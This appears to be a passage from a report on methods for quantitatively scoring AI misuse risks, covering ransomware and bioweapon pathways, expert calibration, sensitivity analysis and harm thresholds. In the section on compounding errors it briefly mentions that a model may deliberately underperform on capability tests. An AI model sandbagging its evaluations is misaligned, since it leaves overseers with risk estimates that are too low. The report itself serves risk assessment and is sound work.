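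Numbers can mislead as much as words when the data behind them are poor. The baseline for small-business ransomware in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* includes an average ransom of $550,000. The researchers started from a survey figure of $106,000 for firms of the relevant size, but suspected it was closer to a median, so they multiplied it by the ratio of mean to median ransom demands in an older survey. They then assumed that 30 per cent of victims pay, as two security companies report, although a third company's survey implies that more than half do. This gives an expected ransom of $165,000 per attack, for which the researchers give a range of $50,000 to $400,000. Each choice is defensible, but a reader who saw only the central figure would think the evidence much better than it is.

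Verbal categories are also quicker to use. At 50 numerical estimates per scenario, each expert would have to make 500 to cover ten scenarios. Experts might rate the same ten verbally in an afternoon, and the assessor might find that three warrant numerical estimates. The assessor might also find that the experts agree on every step of a pathway except one, and can then ask for numbers on that step alone.

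It is less clear whether words are easier to contest. A police officer or laboratory manager without statistical training can dispute a "low" rating and the reasons given for it more easily than the output of a simulation. But *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that a claim such as "AI significantly increases the risk" is much harder to prove wrong than a predicted tenfold rise in losses, which can be checked against the record. Its researchers also altered 3 of 12 probabilities before sending them to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three, which he could hardly have done if all 12 had been rated "medium".

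The practitioners are right that a single figure can hide weak evidence. Their argument is weaker against ranges, which show the uncertainty that a verbal score conceals. An expert who calls a step "unlikely" still has some rough probability in mind, and leaving out the number makes that guess harder to see.

### A numerical method in six steps

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, led both *A Methodology* and *Toward Quantitative Modeling*. The small-business ransomware scenario shows how the method's six steps fit together.

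The assessor first chooses scenarios. The example lists of actors, targets and attack types in *A Methodology* give 560 combinations, too many to model in detail, so the assessor keeps a small set of plausible and important ones. The assessor then describes each scenario by the four factors that make up yearly harm, from the number of actors to the damage per success, and breaks down the chance of success by stage of the attack.

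In the third step, the assessor estimates what every factor would be without AI. For the ransomware scenario, the researchers used the following probabilities, with "low" and "high" marking the ends of a 90 per cent range.

| Stage | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Execution (running malicious code) | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Privilege escalation (gaining more control) | 25% | 70% | 90% |
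| Discovery (mapping the network) | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Lateral movement (spreading to other machines) | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collection (gathering data) | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Command and control (directing the malicious code) | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Exfiltration (copying data out) | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Impact (encrypting the firm's data) | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The best estimates multiply to a 6.4 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds. The researchers assumed 10 criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year, and damage of about $0.8 million per success, mostly the victim's recovery costs. Multiplying these figures gives a baseline loss of $102 million a year.

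The fourth step is to choose tests that indicate what an AI system can do. The researchers used Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles from the earlier malware study, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. They assigned one test to each factor, and some of the matches are loose. For example, they used Cybench to estimate skill at ransom negotiation because some of its puzzles involve cryptography, and better encryption might strengthen the attackers' position. The researchers concede that neither test is ideal for this, and neither measures deception of employees.

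In the fifth step, experts re-estimate each factor for attackers whose AI system can solve tasks up to a stated difficulty. The nine human experts did this for small-business ransomware, and the five simulated experts did it for all nine scenarios.

The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo sampling. In each round, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a random value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get a total loss. After 100,000 rounds, the totals show how common each level of loss is.

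Sampling gives a more realistic range than multiplying the extremes. In the table above, the low values multiply to about 0.1 per cent and the high values to about 43 per cent. Either result would require all nine estimates to be far off in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, that almost never happens, and most draws fall well inside those limits.

The Bayesian network described earlier links the factors to the test scores. When a new AI system comes out, an assessor can enter its test results and recalculate the risk without asking the experts again, as long as the system falls within the range of difficulty they considered.

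### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated total risk was higher with the AI systems available in October 2025 than without AI. The largest proportional rise was for amateurs who trick businesses into paying false invoices. The simulated experts predicted that AI would help them research their targets and write personal messages. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both tests. The "current" results are now a year old, and the researchers had no up-to-date BountyBench scores even then, so those results probably understate how much today's systems could add to the risk.

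In some scenarios, the increase came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, while in others it came mainly from a higher chance of success or more damage. Attempts per attacker were never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts expected criminals to worry about being caught. The researchers calculated each factor's share of the increase from the logarithm of its own increase. If one factor doubles and another rises eightfold, the second gets three times the share, because an eightfold rise is three doublings. With this method, the shares no longer depend on which change the assessor applies first.

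Estimated risk fell in the two remaining scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable states. The simulated experts thought that the AI tools of the time could mislead or slow down a skilled attacker. But part of the fall came from the shape of their ranges. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the method uses a curve whose average is

(minimum + 4 × best guess + maximum) / 6.

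Suppose the baseline is between 10 and 120 attackers, with a best guess of 20 and an average of 35. If an expert then estimates between 15 and 40 attackers with AI, with a best guess of 22, the average falls by almost a third, to about 24, even though the best guess rose by a tenth. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* reports that the simulated experts often lowered the averages this way by giving narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. An assessor should therefore compare best guesses as well as averages before concluding that AI reduces a risk.

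The researchers also found that five stages most influenced changes in the chance of success: initial access, execution, privilege escalation, lateral movement and impact. For small-business ransomware, this result came partly from the method. The researchers left out AI's effect on stages with a baseline of 85 per cent or more, so experts could report an increase only for the other five stages in the table. The omission is reasonable for estimating the total, since a stage at 90 per cent has little room to rise, but it makes the ranking of stages less informative.

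The paired scenarios gave mixed evidence on whether AI lets attackers take on bigger targets. For ransomware, the number of groups attacking small firms rose with AI, but the number attacking large ones barely changed. For sabotage of power networks, the number of attackers rose more for large targets than for small ones, while successful attacks rose less.

The simulated experts' estimates for small-business ransomware are very uncertain. With the AI systems of October 2025, the 90 per cent range is $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year, and the most common result is about $103 million. With a system that could solve every task, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion, and the most common result is $196 million. Even the first range, whose upper end is almost 200 times its lower end, is probably too narrow, because the simulated experts disagreed less than the human ones.

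The $102 million baseline is the product of best guesses, while the $103 million figure is the peak of a simulated distribution. The two methods can give different results even with the same inputs, so comparing the figures does not show that AI adds nothing. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers in decisions and think the results are more useful for setting priorities and showing the direction of change.

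### The assumption of independence

The method allows for dependence between the stages of an attack, because each probability assumes success at the previous stage. It doesn't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, though *A Methodology* acknowledges that more people may try an attack when it is more likely to work.

Ignoring that link can make the average loss too low. Suppose there are either 10 or 50 attackers, each making one attempt, and the success rate is either 2 or 10 per cent, with each value equally likely. If the two are independent, the expected number of successes is 30 × 0.06, or 1.8. If the high success rate always comes with the high number of attackers, the expected number is the average of 0.2 and 5, or 2.6, which is 44 per cent higher. Drawing all the values in a round from one expert captures only part of this link. Someone who expects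 high success may also expect many attackers, but each expert's own values still vary independently.

Rare, very costly attacks can also push the true average above the estimate. Suppose a typical attack costs $1 million but one in a thousand costs $10 billion. The average is about $11 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack may answer $1 million. *A Methodology* recommends modelling these extreme cases separately.

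Other assumptions make the estimates too high. The models assume that safeguards don't limit attackers' use of the AI system, and they leave out new defences that firms might adopt in response. Nobody knows whether these errors cancel out, so the simulated range covers the experts' uncertainty about the inputs but not the uncertainty about the model itself.

### Between words and numbers

Semi-quantitative tools let experts answer in words while a computer does the arithmetic. MINTRISK, a tool for assessing animal diseases, turns verbal answers into probability distributions, combines them and turns the result back into words.

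The extortion example shows how such a tool could work. Its four required steps are all "moderately likely" on the British scale, which means 33 to 66 per cent. Suppose the tool treats every value in that band as equally probable and draws a value for each step separately. The median chance of completing the attack is then about 5.6 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of roughly 3 to 10.5 per cent. More than nine in ten results fall below 10 per cent, so the tool would report "very unlikely", whereas the lowest-score rule gives "moderately likely".

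This kind of tool avoids arithmetic on ranks, but the result depends on choices the expert may never see. If a shared cause put all four steps at the same point in their bands, the range would widen to between 1.4 and 17 per cent, and only about seven draws in ten would fall below 10 per cent. The shape of the distribution also matters, since an expert who chose "moderately likely" may have meant 60 per cent. Such a tool should show experts the numbers behind their words and let them object.

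Another compromise is to use the coarse probability bands that Wisakanto and colleagues propose in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which applies methods from industries such as nuclear power to AI. According to *A Methodology*, the paper combines these bands with levels of harm from marginal to globally catastrophic in a ten-level risk matrix. It suggests estimating likelihood from three probabilities: that an AI system has the dangerous capability, that someone misuses a system with that capability, and that such misuse leads to harm.

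If these probabilities were 0.9, 0.01 and 0.05, the result would be 0.00045, or about 1 in 2,200. An expert may not be able to defend figures that exact, but might be able to choose a band for each. If each band's upper limit is ten times its lower one, multiplying three bands gives a result that spans a factor of 1,000, and multiplying nine, one for each stage in the ransomware table, gives one that spans a factor of a billion. Wide bands therefore suit short chains, so using only three factors makes sense. But the third factor then combines most of the detail of an attack, so the score can't show which stage a safeguard should target.

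All these methods need a pathway to score, and Krisper admits that numbers do little to reveal a missing one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* also acknowledges that its method can't assess entirely new kinds of attack. *Dark Speculation*, a proposal for analysing catastrophic AI risks, tries to fill this gap by combining written scenarios with estimates of their likelihood and damage. A detailed scenario can make an overlooked pathway concrete enough to estimate and show where someone could have intervened.

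Vivid detail in a story can make an event seem more likely, even though each added detail makes that exact event less likely. "Criminals disable a hospital's computers through a supplier" can't be more probable than "criminals disable a hospital's computers". The assessor should therefore ask experts about the general class of attack as well as the particular story. It also helps to have different people write a scenario and estimate its probability, since the writers may have become attached to it.

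### A rule for choosing

An assessor can choose a method by looking at the decision, the available data and the number of steps.

| Situation | Suitable form |
|---|---|
| Sorting many pathways to find those worth studying | Words on an anchored scale, with written reasons |
| One or two steps, little data, and a decision that a small error wouldn't change | Words on an anchored scale, with a separate rating for uncertainty |
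| Three or more required steps, many attempts, or a comparison with and without AI | Numerical ranges for each step, even if they are judgements |
| Incident counts or relevant tests for the main factors | A full simulation, updated as new data arrive |
| A possible harm with no agreed pathway | Written scenarios first, then ranges |

If two rows apply, the team should follow the one that fits the decision it has to make. A team sorting 40 long pathways can begin with verbal categories, because it only needs to find the few that deserve more work. To be safe, it should keep any pathway that one credible expert rates well above the rest. The team needs numbers once it wants to know which of the remaining pathways is worse, or by how much AI raises the risk.

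Poor data are a reason to give wider ranges and rounder figures, but they don't make verbal categories safer for scoring a pathway with many steps. If experts can say only that each of five steps has a 10 to 50 per cent chance of success, the assessor can still calculate that the attack has a chance of between 0.001 and about 3 per cent. Five ratings of "unlikely" would hide the same uncertainty. The calculated range may be too wide to act on, but it shows that the experts need to narrow their estimates before anyone relies on the score.

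Assessors should also stop refining an estimate when more precision can't change the choice. If a company would add a safeguard whenever an attack had more than a 1 per cent chance of success, and the experts' range is 3 to 10 per cent, a month spent narrowing that range would be wasted. If the range is 0.5 to 10 per cent, the assessor should find the step that contributes most to the spread and seek better evidence for it.

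## Testing a score without outcome data

Better evidence can narrow the estimate for one step, but it can't confirm the total. Weather forecasters can test their probabilities directly. Of all the days they give a 10 per cent chance of rain, about a tenth should turn out wet. A forecaster who passes this test at every level of probability is well calibrated. Nobody has the record of outcomes needed to run this test for AI-enabled biological attacks, and nobody will have one soon, since an event with a yearly chance of, say, 0.3 per cent happens about once in 333 years.

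A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's accuracy, even when the forecast is bold. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 per cent. Half of events with that probability should not happen, so the forecast was compatible with either outcome.

Even a full record of successful attacks would test only the overall score, because many sets of step scores give the same product. Suppose one expert scores three steps at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, and another scores each step at 0.2. Both conclude that an attempt has about a 0.8 per cent chance of success, but the first would concentrate every safeguard on the last step, while the second would see no reason to prefer it. Counting successes could not show which expert was right. The number of attempts creates the same problem. One attempt a year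 with a 0.1 per cent chance of success and one attempt a century with a 10 per cent chance both give an average of one success in a thousand years, so an assessor has to observe failures to tell them apart.

### What zero events show

A record with no attacks sets an upper limit on the yearly chance of an attack. The usual limit is the yearly chance that would give only a 5 per cent probability of seeing no attacks over the whole period. For 50 years, the assessor solves (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives a p of 5.8 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of years, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer, 6 per cent.

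| Years without an event | Upper limit on the yearly chance (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A record with no epidemics is consistent with very different rates, so the limit it gives is not an estimate of the rate. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the yearly chance of an epidemic without AI runs from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. The probability of 50 years without an epidemic is 99 per cent at the lower rate and 49 per cent at the higher one. Such a record is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower rate, although the higher rate is 70 times as large.

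An assessor can still use the limit to reject a baseline that is much too high. If the step scores and the number of attempts implied a 10 per cent chance of an attack each year, 50 years without an attack would have had a probability of about 0.5 per cent, and something in the model would almost certainly be wrong. A record with no attacks cannot show that an estimate is too low.

The limit also applies only to years that resemble the one the assessor is scoring. Almost all of those 50 years came before current AI systems. The public has had chatbots for about four years, and four years without an event give a limit of 53 per cent, which rules out almost nothing. Even those four years differ from one another, because the models of 2022 could do much less than today's. An assessor can therefore use the 50-year record to limit the baseline, but not the score with AI.

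### How errors compound

Suppose an assessor scores five difficult steps and is wrong by a factor of three on each. If every score is too low, the total is too low by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. If the errors are independent, some scores will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel and the total will typically be off by a factor of about 12.

The figure of 12 comes from working with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. When independent errors are added, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number. On the logarithmic scale, the combined error from five scores is therefore typically √5, or about 2.24, times as large as the error from one, and 3 to the power of 2.24 is about 12. If each score is exactly three times too high or too low, with equal chance, the possible results are as follows.

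| Direction of the five errors | Error in the total | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 243 times | 6% |
| Four one way, one the other | 27 times | 31% |
| Three one way, two the other | 3 times | 63% |

Real errors are likely to be partly correlated across steps. If the errors in every pair of steps have a correlation of 0.5, the typical spread is a factor of about 70. A step scored at 0.5 can't be three times too low, because no probability exceeds 1. The largest underestimates therefore come from the steps with the lowest scores.

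Errors often share a direction because they share a cause. If experts picture a less capable actor than the one who would reach the later steps, all their later scores will be too low. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a cause specific to AI. Testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, or the model may deliberately underperform. Every score that relies on the test results will then be too low, in every pathway. The researchers expect that this possibility would be the most influential input in a risk model that included it.

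Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give only a very broad plausible range. Even in the favourable case calculated above, a central estimate of 0.1 per cent with a factor of 12 either way covers about 0.008 to 1.2 per cent.

### Testing the experts on questions with known answers

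An assessor who can't check the total score against outcomes can still check the experts who produced it. The test questions used for performance weighting, known as seed questions, can also show whether an expert is overconfident. If a well-calibrated expert gives 90 per cent ranges for the answers to ten seed questions, about nine of the ranges should contain the answer, and six or fewer will do so only about 1 per cent of the time. Ten questions are enough to identify a very overconfident expert but may miss a moderately overconfident one. An expert whose ranges contain the answer only 70 per cent of the time has a 15 per cent chance of giving nine or more correct ranges out of ten.

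The laboratory trial with novices described earlier provided seed questions for biology. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report on 77 people who predicted the trial's results before they were known. They included 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. The table shows their median predictions of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

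| Group | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions. They may have forgotten how hard the work was to learn, though the study can't show that. The groups were small, and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. The result is still a reason not to give specialists extra weight just because of their field.

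Accuracy on these questions had little relation to people's estimates for the whole event. The median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was 0.3 per cent. Among the 15 people with the most accurate predictions, it was 0.18 per cent. That difference is small compared with the disagreement within the panel, where the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Three months later, after learning the results, 65 people estimated the outbreak risk again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and their median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

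The same survey shows how to test whether an expert's answers are consistent. Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7 per cent, 2.3 times the original figure, although novices succeeded in the laboratory five times as often with AI. Taken at face value, these answers are consistent if about a third of the original risk rises in proportion to novices' success, since 2/3 + 5 × 1/3 is 2.33. The rest would come from sources such as trained scientists and laboratory accidents, which the survey's definition includes. An assessor can ask the experts whether they accept such an implication.

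Forecasts of AI capability have been wrong in the opposite direction. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Parry and colleagues did their study, had earlier published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. That survey asked when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched a top group of virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. They thought AI had probably also reached another capability in the survey, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats.

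One panel underestimated how soon AI would do well on a test, and another overestimated how much AI would help a beginner with lab work. Raising every AI score to correct the first error would have made the second worse. An assessor therefore has to check predictions about test results separately from predictions about what people can do with the system.

These results also raise doubts about conditional forecasts. The first panel's median estimate of the risk in 2028 was 1.5 per cent if AI matched the virologists. AI then did so, but the later panel still gave a median of 0.3 per cent. The two surveys had different participants and may have defined the event differently, so the figures don't strictly contradict each other. But the gap suggests that an assessor should ask experts again once a condition has come true, instead of relying on their earlier forecasts.

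Where a trial or a cyber range has measured a single step, the assessor can replace the expert's score with the observed rate. If the expert made the prediction before the measurement, comparing the two also tests the expert's judgment. *A Methodology* proposes registering predictions before studies that compare how people perform at cyber tasks with and without AI, and describes this as likely to be the least noisy check available. But a correct prediction for one step gives little support to the scores for unmeasured ones, such as how many people would try.

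### Planted errors and second panels

A reviewer may approve a list of probabilities without thinking hard about any of them, and planting errors is one way to check. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes such a test on its baseline for ransomware against small businesses. The researchers changed three of the twelve probabilities, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert. They warned him that it might contain false values, but didn't tell him how many or where.

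| Stage | Original | Altered | Expert's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collection | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

Each of his objections was in the direction of the original value. This is useful evidence that an attentive specialist can notice errors of this size in a field he knows, but the test was very small, and its one participant had been told to expect false values. The paper doesn't report how he responded to the nine unaltered probabilities. If he disputed most of those too, catching the three false ones would mean little. The originals were also the team's own estimates, so the test shows that he agreed with them more than with the altered figures, but not that they were right.

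The total would have hidden the errors. Two of the changes raised a probability and one lowered it, so together they reduced the chance of completing the attack only from 6.4 to 3.9 per cent, and few reviewers would find either figure odd. An assessor who repeats the test should therefore have several reviewers examine each step score, and should report false alarms as well as errors caught.

A second panel tests how much the score depends on who was invited. Righetti notes that Bunn and Mueller reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism with similar models. If a second panel scores the same pathway without seeing the first panel's answers and its score is ten times higher, the range either panel reports alone is too narrow. Agreement is harder to interpret because, as *A Methodology* concedes, two methods that agree can both be wrong.

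### Changing the inputs

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the total changes when an input changes. In the ransomware baseline, the range for execution is 20 to 90 per cent, and varying that stage alone across its range moves the total from 2.6 to 11.5 per cent. Varying only lateral movement, from 50 to 80 per cent, moves the total from 4.9 to 7.9 per cent. Evidence about execution would therefore narrow the result much more than evidence about lateral movement.

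Changing one input at a time can make a score seem more robust than it is, because errors with a shared cause move several inputs together. The total is 0.4 per cent when initial access, execution and privilege escalation are all at the low ends of their ranges, and 22 per cent when all three are at the high ends. An assessor should calculate both totals and state which shared cause the high total represents, such as a target with unusually weak defences.

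The assessor also needs to vary the model's structure, for example by removing a step that an attacker might skip, adding a second route, or letting success at one step raise the chance of the next. If a reasonable change to the structure alters the result more than the full range of expert scores does, more interviews about the scores will not help much. These sensitivity tests do not compare the model with real events. They also cannot cover a pathway that nobody thought of, so a score can pass all of them and still miss the most likely attack.

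### Comparing the score with a direct judgement

Experts can also estimate the chance of the whole event without scoring any steps. The main figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey are direct estimates of this kind. The institute describes the survey as the largest study of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. The figures seem at first to support Righetti's stepwise model. He estimates the yearly chance of an epidemic without AI at 0.15 per cent, and the median specialist in the survey estimated it at 0.3 per cent.

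The two figures describe different events, however. Righetti's figure covers attacks by one to five people that kill more than 10,000, while the survey's covers any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The survey's wider range of causes should raise its figure, but its higher death threshold should lower it. Without knowing the size of either effect, nobody can tell how close the two figures should be.

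Comparing the increases in risk is more informative. Righetti's hypothetical AI system enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a known virus, which raises the yearly risk by about 0.85 percentage points. The survey asked about AI that enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median specialist put the yearly risk with such AI at 1.25 per cent, an increase of 0.95 points. The specialists expected about the same increase in risk from a far larger gain in ability. Righetti also assumes that his system helps with planning and that more people would make an attempt, which may explain part of this mismatch. An assessor could trace the remaining disagreement by asking the specialists how many people they expected to try.

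An assessor can also use the survey to check how the scoring model treats safeguards. If AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, the median specialist expected the risk to fall from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent, which would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. The assessor can lower the scores for the steps those two measures affect and see whether the scoring model gives a similar reduction. If the reduction is much smaller, either the specialists were too hopeful or the scoring model contains a route that the safeguards don't cover.

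A direct judgement has no outcome data behind it either, so it can't serve as the right answer. The two estimates also aren't fully independent, since the institute helped Righetti run the survey of his reviewers. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right. A large mismatch would be more informative, because at least one estimate would have to be badly wrong.

### The Homeland Security precedent

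The United States government has already tried to score biological attacks on a large scale. Under a presidential directive requiring regular assessments of the threat, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in January 2006. At DHS's request, the National Research Council reviewed the work in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The council found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, needlessly complicated probability models, and far more detail than the data could support. It also questioned how DHS had modelled terrorists.

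The reviewers found all of this without attack data, by checking the arithmetic and comparing the detail in the model with the evidence behind it. Outside recalculation is therefore among the tests of a misuse score that take the least effort, and one of the few that can prove a result wrong. It requires the assessor to release the formulas and inputs, which may be difficult when some inputs are sensitive.

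The objection about terrorists is more fundamental. The assessment gave fixed probabilities to their choices, as an engineer might to the failure of a valve. But terrorists, unlike valves, may respond to stronger defenses at one target by choosing another.

Suppose attackers choose route A 70 per cent of the time and route B 30 per cent, and the routes succeed 10 and 8 per cent of the time. The average chance of success is 9.4 per cent. A new safeguard cuts success on route A to 2 per cent. If the model keeps the attackers' choices fixed, the average falls to 3.8 per cent, and the safeguard appears to remove 60 per cent of the risk. If the attackers notice and all switch to route B, the average is 8 per cent, and the safeguard removes only 15 per cent.

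The department prepared a technical reply, DHS (2008), to a draft of the review and said publicly that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later assessments. The risk analysts Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009) gave a fuller defence in *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*. They pointed out that governments and businesses had used this kind of analysis for more than 30 years, in fields from industrial safety to medicine, but acknowledged that its use for terrorism was new and controversial.

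Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, accepted that terrorists are intelligent and may adapt to defences. But they argued that every probability depends on what the assessor knows at the time, whether it concerns a terrorist's choice, a natural hazard or a machine. To account for adaptation, they suggested adding tools such as game theory, which works out how each side would respond to the other, and system dynamics, which simulates feedback over time.

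The defenders are right that a probability can express uncertainty about a person's choice. A police force that doesn't know which of two banks a gang will rob can reasonably put the chances at 70 and 30 per cent. Their argument works for estimating today's risk under today's defences, but less well for comparing safeguards, because posting guards outside the first bank would change those chances. The gang may also know something the police don't, such as which bank has a broken alarm, so the police could send the guards to the wrong place even if their estimate was well calibrated.

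A misuse assessor can test for this weakness without waiting for an attack. The assessor adds a hypothetical safeguard to one route and asks the experts to score the whole pathway again, including the attackers' choice of route. If only the protected route's score falls, the scoring model has the same fault as the 2006 assessment. Likewise, a company that restricts its own AI system has to ask how many would-be attackers would move to another one.

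### Cyber incidents as a partial base rate

Cyber misuse offers the best chance of checking part of a score against real events, because some attacks using AI have now been documented. *A Methodology* cites a November 2025 Anthropic report on what the company called the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber-espionage campaign. It also describes a study by Rodriguez and colleagues that drew on more than 12,000 real-world cases of AI use in cyberattacks.

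Such reports can show that a step is possible, which matters if experts had scored it as nearly impossible. A large collection of them can also show which stages of an attack criminals most often use AI for. If an assessor predicted that AI would mainly help criminals deceive employees, but most recorded cases involved writing malicious code, the assessor would need to recheck the step scores.

The reports don't give a rate of success. A single known campaign in a year is statistically compatible with a true average of 0.03 to 5.6 a year, even if investigators detect every campaign. In practice they miss some. An AI company can look for misuse on its own service, but it can't watch someone who runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer. And when a criminal is known to have asked an AI system for help, the attack may still have failed, or the help may have made no difference.

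Changes from 2025 to 2026 are hard to interpret for the same reason. Suppose investigators found 20 AI-assisted break-ins in the first year and 60 in the second. Attacks may have tripled, or there may have been 200 in both years, with investigators finding 10 per cent of them in the first and 30 per cent in the second. An assessor also has to leave out any case, however serious, in which an AI system broke into a real network during a test without anyone intending harm, because the base rate is for a pathway that begins with a person's intention.

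Total crime figures avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on anyone spotting the AI, but they dilute its effect. If a tenth of criminals use AI and it doubles their success rate, successful attacks rise by only 10 per cent. An ordinary year-to-year change in crime could easily hide that.

Large predicted effects are easier to check. One model in *A Methodology* predicts a substantial increase in a common form of ransomware attack once AI systems can solve every task in BountyBench, the set of real software flaws. In these attacks, criminals both lock a victim's data and threaten to publish it. The researchers expect attacks per criminal group to rise enough for companies that track such groups to notice. If AI systems solve every task and attacks per group stay flat, the model will need revision.

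Even then, the cause of a change may be unclear, because AI systems and criminals' use of them keep changing together. *A Methodology* advises recording what the best open and closed models can do at the time of each observation. Touzet and colleagues likewise want risk models updated as new incidents and test results arrive. An incident rate for 2025 reflects the models attackers had that year, and they may be using better ones by the time there are enough cases to calculate the rate precisely.

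The cyber counts can't replace the missing data in biology. A criminal whose message fails to deceive one employee can send another message within the hour, so attempts are frequent and each takes little effort. Someone trying to make a virus may need months for a single attempt and may stop after the first failure. An assessor who applied the cyber rate to biology would misjudge both how often people try and how often they succeed.

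## Using the score in a decision

How accurate a score must be depends on its use. An assessor can misjudge the overall chance of an attack and still correctly identify which step to block.

### Four uses of a score

Finding the limiting step, the required step with the lowest chance of success, takes the least information. In the extortion example, this step is spread, at 0.4, just below getting in, at 0.44. The assessor doesn't need to know how many criminal groups there are or how large a ransom is. The scores only have to be right relative to each other, so spread would still have the lowest score if the experts had overrated every step by a quarter. However, few panels could reliably distinguish 0.4 from 0.44.

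To rank safeguards, the assessor must estimate what share of the total each would remove. Halving the chance of spread would halve the chance of a payment. Fixing the software flaw would lower the chance of getting in from 0.44 to 0.3, which would cut the chance of a payment by about a third. Limiting spread is therefore the better choice if attackers don't change their methods in response. This holds whether one in ten disrupted firms pays or nine in ten, because that rate multiplies both results.

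Comparing two pathways is harder, because an error in one may not appear in the other. Suppose each total is typically off by a factor of 12, as in the earlier example of five difficult steps, and the errors are unrelated. A pathway that scores four times as high as another would then be less likely than the other about a third of the time. The assessor also needs to know the number of attempts and the harm per success wherever these differ between the pathways.

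Declaring a risk acceptable requires an absolute estimate, because the assessor compares the total with a fixed limit and errors in the inputs do not cancel. With 500 attempts a year and $100,000 per payment, the extortion groups take $2.2 million a year, which a regulator with a limit of $3 million would accept. If 90 per cent of disrupted firms pay instead of 50 per cent, the groups take about $4 million a year and the regulator would reject the risk, although the ranking of safeguards stays the same.

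Someone also has to choose the limit, because a probability model can't. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concludes in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that deciding which risks are worth the benefits requires public discussion. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) thinks numerical risk levels could help people compare risks with benefits, but finds the benefits hard to estimate. It also points out that society bears the combined risk from all AI companies. If 20 companies each accepted an independent 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 2 per cent a year. Raman and colleagues recommend acting well before the estimate reaches the limit, to leave a margin of safety.

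### A cyber threshold based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues attempted an absolute estimate in July 2026. They wanted a minimum threshold that all AI companies would share and outsiders could check, though each company could set a stricter one. For each misuse pathway, they calculate expected yearly harm (attempts × chance of success × harm per success) with and without AI. They add up the differences and adjust the total for how the company releases the model.

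In their cyber calculation, they divide an estimated $500 billion a year in global damage among ten pathways, choosing numbers of attempts, success rates and losses that add up to that total. For stolen passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20 per cent more with it. They also assume that 12 per cent of the extra attempts succeed and that each success costs $10,000, so AI adds $19.2 billion a year in damage. Over all ten pathways, they estimate that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion a year.

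This method counts only the extra attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the original 80 million attempts from 10 to 12 per cent, password theft alone would add another $16 billion.

Anterola and colleagues compare their results with $1 billion, a figure from SB-53, a California law on catastrophic AI risks.

| Who can use the model | Estimated extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion |
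| The public, online | $67.9 billion |
| The public, online with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

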